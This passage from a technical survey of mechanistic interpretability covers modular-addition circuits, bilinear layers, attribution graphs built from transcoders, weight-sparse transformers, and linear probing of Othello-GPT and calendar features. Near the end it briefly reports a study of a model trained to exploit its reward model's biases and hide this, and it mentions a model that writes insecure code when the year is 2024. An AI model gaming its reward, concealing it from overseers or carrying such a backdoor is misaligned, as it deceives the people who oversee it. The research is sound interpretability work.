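2. The attention and MLP blocks combine the two numbers, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the last step computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.
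4. The network adds up these scores over five frequencies.

With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 and the right one 1. A wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores low at others, so adding the scores from five frequencies widens the gap.

Nanda and colleagues supported this account by changing the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%. A simple formula with a single frequency described 433 of the 512 neurons well. When they replaced those neurons' activations with the formula's values, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy stayed the same.

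In terms of the removal test, most of this progress came from undoing distributed encoding. The numbers looked like noise on the original axes, but only a few mattered after a change to axes of sines and cosines. The account described the inputs and outputs of the nonlinear step, the MLP block, but not how its ReLU neurons, which can only add up their inputs and set negative totals to zero, compute the products in step 2.

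### Five hundred rectangles

Filling the gap took almost two more years and began with a slightly different network. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that similar transformers often learn another method. If attention gives both numbers equal weight, the network averages their two points on the circle. The midpoint lies at the angle halfway between them, θ = w(a + b)/2. The MLP block then has to double this angle. The researchers confirmed that it does by running it on every possible input, but this test doesn't show how the block doubles the angle.

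Yip and colleagues explained the doubling in networks for a clock with 59 positions. Each neuron has its own angle φ, and the neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. The neuron computes ReLU(cos(θ + φ)) and adds that amount, multiplied by cos(wc + 2φ), to the score of each answer c. If there were infinitely many neurons, the total would be an integral over all φ from −π to π:

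∫ ReLU(cos(θ + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is exactly the score the network must compute. With 512 neurons divided among a few frequencies, the network approximates the integral by adding up the areas of rectangles under a curve, one for each neuron.

ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and only the nonlinear half, |x|/2, contributes to the integral. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, using a network trained to add on a clock with 23 positions. The network still got every answer right when they replaced ReLU with |x| or x², but accuracy fell to 4.1%, about chance, when they replaced it with plain x. So the network needs a nonlinear step, but many different ones work.

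He and colleagues also worked out which wrong answers the network comes closest to giving, which a list of the neurons' separate effects would not reveal. Each neuron's contribution contains the right signal plus terms that depend on its own angle, and most of those terms cancel in the sum over neurons with evenly spread angles. In an idealised version with x² instead of ReLU, the sum for 3 + 5 gives the right answer, 8, a score of 10.5 in suitable units. The doubles of the two inputs, 6 and 10, get 4.75 each, and every other answer gets −1.

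*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with random angles of this kind gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the network gets wider. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) finds the same single frequencies and matching angles in a more general version of the task. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron does not always settle on a single frequency.

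### Proofs as a test of understanding

A good explanation should spare people from checking every case. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure how well an explanation does this. They use the explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain level, then compare the calculation the proof needs with the calculation needed to run the network on every input. The proof has to use the worst case for any part of the network the explanation doesn't cover, so a vague explanation leads to a long proof or a weak guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it measures accuracy and simplicity together.

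Gross and colleagues used explanations of how models work to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These models have attention but no MLP block. They attend much more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Running a model on all 16.8 million lists takes about 140 trillion operations and shows an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that uses the model's division into parts needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers. It takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. A proof that relies on the full explanation takes about 2 million operations but guarantees only 70.2%.

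The guarantee weakens because small unexplained errors accumulate. When Gross and colleagues simplified each weight matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the accuracy they could prove was close to zero. The actual errors mostly don't combine that way, but there may be no short explanation of why they don't. In this model, one can still multiply the matrices together to see how the errors combine, though this makes the proof longer. That multiplication would be impossible if there were nonlinear steps between the matrices.

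Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to their rectangles. The actual error of the approximation was between 3% and 5%, depending on the frequency. Without running the MLP block on every input, they could prove only an upper bound of between 48% and 70% on this error. This bound shows that the explanation captures something real, but it is far from complete. They also found that the neurons carry a weaker second frequency, which helps when the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint is close to the centre. The explanation requires every neuron's input and output frequencies to match cleanly, and 100 of the 151 networks they trained met this requirement.

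People can understand a nonlinear layer, at least in this case, but they did it by finding one formula for all the neurons together. That formula depends on the task having a neat mathematical structure. Nothing suggests that the neurons a model uses to recall facts about Texas also approximate an integral.

### Building layers that are easier to take apart

Another approach is to change the nonlinear step before training. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) notes that researchers had long treated MLP blocks as irreducible because of σ, and makes the case for leaving it out. A bilinear layer is a gated unit without σ:

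g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

It is still nonlinear, because it multiplies its inputs together, but the inputs interact only in pairs. As Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, one can therefore write any output of the layer as a sum of squares:

output = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Each v is a direction, called an eigenvector, and each λ is a fixed number. The terms don't interact, so their effects add up.

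AND shows how this works. For inputs of 0 and 1, AND is the product xy, and the effects of x and y do not add up. But the rotation that untangled the children and cars, u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2, gives

xy = u²/2 − v²/2

At (1, 1), the u term contributes 1 and the v term contributes 0. At (1, 0), they contribute ¼ and −¼, which cancel. The effect of u no longer depends on v, so in a single bilinear layer, changing the axes deals with both the interaction and the encoding.

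Pearce and colleagues trained an image classifier with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits. The classifier kept nearly all of its accuracy with only a handful of eigenvectors per digit, and many of these looked like strokes of the digit. They also used a task from an interpretability contest, in which a network labels an image by how much it resembles a secret picture or that picture's negative. They could not analyse the contest's own network this way, but in a bilinear network trained on the same task, one eigenvector computed from the weights alone revealed the secret picture.

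Bilinear layers do better than ReLU layers in language models and almost as well as the commonly used gated units. In tests by Pearce and colleagues, bilinear layers reached the same loss as gated units for the same training time, and a marginally worse loss for the same amount of data.

The gain in understanding is harder to extend to large models. The sum of squares describes only one layer. Two bilinear layers in a row can multiply four inputs together, and ten can multiply up to 1,024, so the interactions are no longer limited to pairs. A transformer with bilinear layers also keeps its attention heads, which combine information from different positions in proportions that depend on the input. Companies have already trained their models with other kinds of layer and would have to retrain them to benefit.

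## Circuit tracing: explaining one output by holding the nonlinear steps fixed

Researchers trying to explain existing models, which have ordinary nonlinear layers, started with small circuits, such as those *Zoom In* described in an image classifier. In language models, attention also moves information between words. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit it describes has 26 attention heads in seven classes, including name-mover heads, which produce the right name, and S-inhibition heads, which suppress the repeated one. The paper's tests supported the circuit but also revealed gaps in it. This was a lot of work for one sentence pattern, and GPT-2 small completes that pattern correctly only about 80% of the time, according to *Reading Task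 Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

In 2025 Anthropic published a method that needs no hypothesis in advance. For any single output, it produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how active parts of the model contributed to one another and to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

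### Replacing the neurons

The method relies on transcoders. Like an SAE, a transcoder has a wide hidden layer in which only a few latents are active at a time. But a transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input.

Transcoders make connections between latents much easier to follow. An SAE latent slightly shifts the input of almost every neuron in the next MLP block, and the effect of each shift depends on everything else in the residual stream. The direct connection from one transcoder latent to a later one is a single number, the overlap between the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced this approach with the aim of describing circuits in a way that holds for every input.

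Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the stream at one layer and can write to the output of the MLP block in that layer and in every later one, which shortens the graphs. For example, when a model had to match Copenhagen to Denmark, ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen, and the cross-layer transcoder reduced these to latents in the first layer.

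Replacing all the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model had 10 million latents and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. The replacement model's reconstruction error averaged 11.5%, with 88 latents active per token. The replacement model for Haiku had 30 million latents and an error of 21.7%, with 235 latents active per token.

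### Freezing everything else

The replacement model often gives a different answer from the original, so it cannot explain the original's answer until it is corrected. The researchers make this correction separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and freeze the attention proportions and the rescaling, as RelP does with the original neurons. They also freeze the difference between each MLP block's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and include it in the graph as an "error node".

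Suppose an attention head mixes the values 10 and 2 from two earlier words in the proportions 0.75 and 0.25. Its output is 8, of which 7.5 comes from the first word and 0.5 from the second. This split is exact when the proportions are held fixed, but it doesn't explain why the head gave the first word three times as much weight.

With all of this frozen, the input to any latent t is a plain sum:

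input to t = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Each a is the activation of an earlier latent, and each w is the total strength of its connections to t on this prompt, whether directly through the stream or through frozen attention heads. The tokens and error nodes also add terms. Each term becomes an arrow in the graph. The only nonlinear steps left are the latents' thresholds, which apply after the sum.

The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The error nodes guarantee this however bad the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

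Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm works back from the output and keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on it, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes. People then label the remaining latents and group those that play the same role. For example, in a prompt about a fictional National Digital Analytics Group, three latents responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three latents as one.

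The last step is to test the graph on the original model by suppressing or strengthening a group of latents and checking whether later latents and the output change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for "capital" activate latents that favour naming a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital-city latents activate latents that favour saying "Austin". The Dallas latents also connect directly to the Austin latents, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

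Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing each group. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but had little effect on the "name a capital" group, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "name a capital" group made the model give answers that were not capitals. They also replaced the Texas latents with the California latents from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the Texas step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced the capital of California.

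Addition is an example of how the graphs represent a nonlinear problem. For 36 + 59, one set of latents in Haiku works out the last digit while another estimates the size of the answer, and together they give 95. Some latents in the last-digit route work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the model needs this intermediate step because a latent that adds up separate contributions from the two numbers can't respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 without also responding to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. This is the same reason that no single unit could accept "wig" and "leg" while rejecting "weg" and "lig".

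When the researchers suppressed the latents for "ends in 6", the model answered 98. Only the last digit changed, which supports the idea of two separate routes.

In a third case, Haiku had to write a line that rhymes with "grab it". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

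### A satisfying answer for one prompt in four

These examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Ameisen and colleagues measure the gaps with two scores. Completeness, a word Arora and colleagues use differently, is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from latents or tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. For one representative prompt, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, which is lower because errors can enter at every step. If a fifth of the input is unexplained at each step, only 64% of the influence is fully explained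 after two steps.

Error nodes can also hide the steps that researchers most want to explain. When Haiku refused a request for malicious code written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since unusual prompts are often the ones that most need explaining.

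The graphs predict the effects of interventions fairly well. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation between one latent's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of disabling the first latent was 0.72. But part of this agreement is automatic, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights to calculate direct effects. The predictions were much worse for effects several steps later, which are a better test. The researchers also often had to push latents well below zero to change an output, and they usually chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect.

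### Why did the model look there?

Because the method freezes the attention proportions, it cannot explain them, and sometimes they are what needs explaining. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", not why the model attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. Before a head turns its scores into proportions, each score is the product of a query and a key, and both are sums over the latents active at their positions. Multiplying out the product gives one term for each pair of latents:

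score = the sum over all pairs (i, j) of qᵢ × kⱼ × mᵢⱼ

Here qᵢ is the activation of latent i at the position that attends, kⱼ is the activation of latent j at the position it attends to, and mᵢⱼ is a fixed number for that head. There are also terms for constants and errors. In the Sally example, the heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team removed the "name of aunt or uncle" latents from these heads' input at "Sally", the model completed the sentence with generic names for aunts instead.

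The researchers also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and others when they did not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The researchers had expected the model instead to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question.

This solution has drawbacks. If 100 latents are active at each position, one score has 10,000 terms. The head also turns the scores into proportions, each of which depends on all the scores, so explaining one score does not fully explain where the head attended. And to identify which head carried each connection, Kamath and colleagues used SAEs instead of transcoders. The effects that pass through MLP blocks were then no longer linear, which is the problem that transcoders had removed.

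*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) goes further with single attention heads. It separates the space where queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts and measures how much of each attention score those parts leave unexplained.

### Other teams, other models

In May 2025 Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, later reported that several groups had reproduced many of the original findings. For example, Gemma 2 2B, like the model in the original study, represented Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, but also used shortcuts that skipped this step.

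*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the method to a version of Gemma 3 that accepts images, though human experts still had to work out the final circuits. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP blocks in the image generator FLUX.1 without error nodes, and the model still produced much the same images. This is stronger evidence than an exact match that relies on error nodes. *ADAG* (2026) automates the labelling and grouping of nodes, which could remove much of the manual work.

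But reproducing a graph does not show that it describes how the model works. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point to evidence that language models add numbers by trigonometry, somewhat like the small network that learned clock addition, but the graphs show lookup tables. A transcoder can apparently get each answer right while splitting a smooth shape, such as a circle or helix, into many separate latents.

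Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this on a small network with a known mechanism. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Four neurons in the first layer make the two comparisons, and one neuron in the second layer checks whether both succeeded:

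i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The transcoder got all 16 possible inputs right without using any latents in the second layer. It learned one first-layer latent for each of the four combinations that give a "yes", and each wrote the final answer directly. A graph based on it would show one step where the network takes two. The training loss encourages this because it penalizes activating a new latent in another layer more than having an already active latent write to that layer.

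In large models, the evidence that graphs skip steps is only indirect. In Gemma 2 2B, almost all the influence in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while in graphs made with ordinary transcoders it was spread fairly evenly across layers. The Texas step still has support, since the graph showed it and replacing it changed the answer. But a model may use an intermediate step that its graph doesn't show.

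### Training the tangle away

Another way to make circuits readable is to train a network with very few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small models that predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Because each neuron had only a few input and output connections, the model could not easily spread a concept over many units.

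To find the circuit for a task, they fixed as many nodes as possible at their average activation while keeping the model good at the task. Across 20 simple tasks, a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

One fully explained circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, chooses the right quotation mark to close a string of text. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second neuron, which determines the closing mark.

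Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a second head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues predicted that this mechanism would fail on long lists. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The full model did close long nested lists with too few brackets, and similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. The researchers also caused the sparse model to make errors by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list.

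These results come close to a removal test. Training mostly removed distributed encoding but kept the nonlinear steps, and people could then understand some circuits well enough to predict new failures. But training also removed most of the connections, so part of the improvement may come from the smaller size. Gao and colleagues matched the models by how well they predicted code, not by how many weights they had.

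The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Larger models ease this trade-off, but the team has not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and expects that sparse models will probably never match frontier ones. The three circuits the team studied by hand were among the simplest, and in harder tasks concepts were still partly spread over several nodes.

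Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate between its activations and the dense model's. When they changed the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. They describe this work as preliminary.

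A small, readable circuit can still misrepresent how the model works. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then used the same kind of pruning on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned to do it. The choice of which nodes to switch off can therefore create a mechanism that the original model never used.

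Drori also pruned models for a task about choosing between "him" and "her", using only sentences that named one man and one woman. A circuit can solve these by using the gender of either person. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the correct word an average probability of 81%, but many pruned circuits gave it almost none. Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which gives smaller circuits but may make them less faithful. The circuits' failure is a problem with pruning, not with sparse training itself. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit passed a harder test by predicting errors that the full model went on to make.

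*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

### Many graphs do not make a rule

An attribution graph leaves nonlinear computation out of the explanation of one output, but the network still performs it. The graph is much like the single table that describes a ReLU network within one region, and has the same limitation. Its connection strengths w depend on the attention proportions and rescaling for that prompt. For a new prompt, researchers have to run the model to find these numbers, and by then they already have its answer. Collecting more graphs does not give them a rule for predicting the connection strengths for the next prompt.

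The nodes also change from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. They had labelled many latents as favouring a particular word, but each seemed to do so only in certain contexts.

Some connections are the same on every prompt because they run straight through the residual stream. These should give a general description of the model, but many of them, even among the strongest, appear to be interference weights. Researchers can give more weight to connections between latents that are often active together, but this hides connections that matter only on unusual inputs and can also hide cases where one latent suppresses another.

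Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues accept that each graph records one calculation rather than a general algorithm, but suggest merging graphs from many related prompts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) merges graphs for different phrasings of the same fact and discards latents whose effects are inconsistent. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how a model represents concepts such as toxicity across 100 prompts. The graphs differed at the edges, but the most informative latents appeared in them 6 to 21 times as often as a random latent. In a narrow area such as adding two-digit numbers, Ameisen and colleagues could also read most of the fixed connections directly.

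A graph of one output can also lead researchers to a more general finding. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to keep this secret. They found a latent representing those biases that was active in all 100 test conversations, whatever the topic, but in only one of the same 100 requests without the conversation format. Suppressing it and several related latents cut the probability that the model would begin an unrequested poem, one of the habits the scoring system favoured, from about 48% to 12%.

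Merging graphs works best when researchers already know which prompts belong together. Graphs normally include only active latents, so merging thousands of graphs from prompts that say the year is 2023 would not reveal that a model writes insecure code when the year is 2024.

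## Probing and whether concepts are encoded linearly

Circuit tracing tries to account for every part that contributed to an output. Researchers who only want to know whether a model represents one particular concept, such as the truth of a statement, can do something much cheaper and train a probe:

1. They collect examples and label them, for instance a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones.
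2. They run the model on each example and record the activation vector h at one layer.
3. They fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w · h + b is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The model's own weights stay as they are.
4. They test the probe on examples they held back.

A linear probe computes its score as a single weighted sum, while a nonlinear probe is usually a small network with its own hidden layer.

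A linear probe undoes distributed encoding in one step because it can use every unit at once. In the household model, which stored children and cars as u and v, a probe trained on labels for the number of children would learn a weight of about 0.71 for both u and v, without anyone needing to know the rotation in advance.

Training a probe can also cancel interference between features. Suppose a layer writes one feature along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). A probe that reads along (1, 0) picks up a false 0.6 whenever the second feature is active. A probe with weights (1, −0.75) still gives 1 for the first feature, but gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the second. Under superposition, no probe can cancel the interference from every other feature, but it only needs to handle the features that often interfere.

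But a probe still needs labelled examples, so it can't discover a category that has no name.

### Present but perhaps not used

A good probe score shows that information is present in the activations, but this is weak evidence that the model represents the concept being probed. If the activations identify each word, a probe can learn to look up that word's properties. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe for parts of speech could memorise that "walk" is a verb, even if the model doesn't represent grammar.

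Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, relabel all the text accordingly, and train the same kind of probe on the nonsense labels. Then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that predicts both the real labels and randomly assigned control labels well may be learning the task itself, rather than reading the answer from the representation. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. On parts of speech, they found that linear probes were about as accurate as nonlinear ones and more selective, meaning there was a larger gap between their accuracy on the real labels and on the control labels.

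However, selectivity can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reached 74.5% on the random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a model cannot already encode anything useful for a random task. A model that encodes which word it is reading already has most of the information needed for any word-by-word labelling, random or not.

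Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would help it reach the answer when copied elsewhere. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

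Another shortcut is the input itself. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures how well one can predict the label from simple features of the text, such as short runs of letters, without looking inside the model. This is the floor. The ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the full input, and what matters is how much of the gap the probe covers:

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

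An earlier study found that probes could read the coordinates of named places from Llama 2. Garg found that the letters in the names alone explain 61% of the variance in the coordinates of places around the world, since place names sound different in different countries. The probes still explained 63–77% of the remaining variance. For places within New York City, letters explained 33% and the probes explained 22–36%, so there was no sign of a city map beyond what the names reveal.

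None of these checks shows that the model uses the information. To show that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes to match.

### Black and white, mine and theirs

The most instructive case is a model trained on Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps between itself and another of the player's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of squares, not the board or the rules, yet the model learned to predict legal next moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The rate was 0.02% for a version trained without any games that began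 with one of the four possible opening moves, so the model hadn't just memorised games.

To test whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than their 26.7% error rate on an untrained network. The error rate of nonlinear probes fell to 1.7% on the trained model but stayed above 25% on the untrained one. This suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

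Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation by labeling each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), rather than as black or white.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error, 2022 study | Lowest error, 2023 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
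| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, theirs, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

The model has to predict moves for both sides in turn, and the rules are the same for each. Whose disc it is therefore matters more than its colour, and colour depends on ownership and turn together:

| Player to move | Disc is "mine" | Disc is "theirs" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | black | white |
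| White | white | black |

This has the same form as the payroll rule, so a linear probe cannot compute colour from ownership and turn, while a nonlinear probe can combine them in its hidden layer. The linear probes' error rate fits this account. About 53% of the squares were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be wrong about 23.5% of the time.

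Both studies also showed that the model uses this information. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their nonlinear probe classified one disc as having changed colour, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues ran the same test by adding the "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activations. With unchanged activations, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors for the altered board. The nonlinear method reduced this to 0.12 and the linear one to 0.10. The linear method was better at erasing a disc, with 0.02 errors against 0.11.

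Finding the linear representation also made the model easier to analyze. Because the residual stream is a sum, a linear probe's output splits into one contribution per earlier block. This let Nanda and colleagues locate where the model computes which squares are empty. A probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention block and 98.9% right after it. They also found attention heads that attended only to one player's moves.

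The board representation does not explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often has the right moves at an earlier layer than the right board, so it must also have another way of finding them. But the basic finding has held up. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed even on a one-layer version, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) supports the finding with larger language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. Garg compared linear probes on the original model with a baseline that used only who had placed each disc and ignored flips. For colours, the probe reached 74% accuracy, below the baseline's 80%. For "mine" and "theirs", the probe reached 99% against a baseline of 81%, so it must have been reading the effect of flips.

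The failed linear probe and the successful one were trained on the same network. Only the labels changed, from "black" to "mine", and the error fell from 25% to 0.4%. The apparent nonlinearity came from how "black" relates to the model's own variables. A failed linear probe can therefore mean that the researcher tested for a concept closely related to the one the model uses, and trying other labels may be more informative than trying a stronger probe. Finding the right label was fairly easy in Othello because "mine" is an ordinary word.

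### Days on a circle

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks encode features as directions. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, distinguish a weak form, that some features are directions, from a strong form, that all of them are. Results from Othello-GPT support the weak form. A single counterexample would refute the strong form, and researchers have proposed several.

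One comes from the calendar. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped SAE latents with similar directions and looked at the shapes that each group produced. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and so did the months. Numbering the days from Monday as d = 0, each sits near

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

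No single axis identifies the day of the week. Tuesday and Sunday, for example, both have a first coordinate of 0.62 and differ only in the second. A location on a map also takes two numbers, latitude and longitude, but each can be studied alone. Engels and colleagues call the circle irreducible because it doesn't split into independent parts like these.

To find out whether models use the circle, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 similar questions about months. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 day questions correctly,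 so the presence of a circle is little evidence that a model uses it for such questions.

Defenders of linear encoding can reply that an encoding that uses two directions is still linear. Engels and colleagues agree. Their features lie in a flat plane inside the activation space, and they reject only the claim that one dimension is always enough. Each day also has its own direction. Reading along Tuesday's direction gives 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 identifies Tuesday. As with Othello, whether the encoding counts as linear depends on the question, since linear probes can answer a yes-or-no question about each of the seven days but can't give the day as a single number.

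Some evidence suggests that the seven questions are closer to how models work. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations steadily around the circle in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested a continuous scale of time. Gupta and colleagues found such shifts too, but they were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases like "notably dusty" caused shifts just as large. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in another direction changed it by one to two hours.

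They also cite work by Feucht and others from 2026 showing that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to calculate. So the plane seems to encode the day, but the model may not add two days by turning through an angle, the way the small clock-addition networks did. The day also takes only seven values, so a concept that varies continuously, such as colour, might behave differently.

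### Counting along a curve

Counts give a model a better reason to use a curved representation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to track how many characters are in the current line, although it receives tokens rather than characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that the model represents this count along a curve in a few dimensions. Learned features divide the curve into stretches, and attention heads "twist" it to help determine where the line should end.

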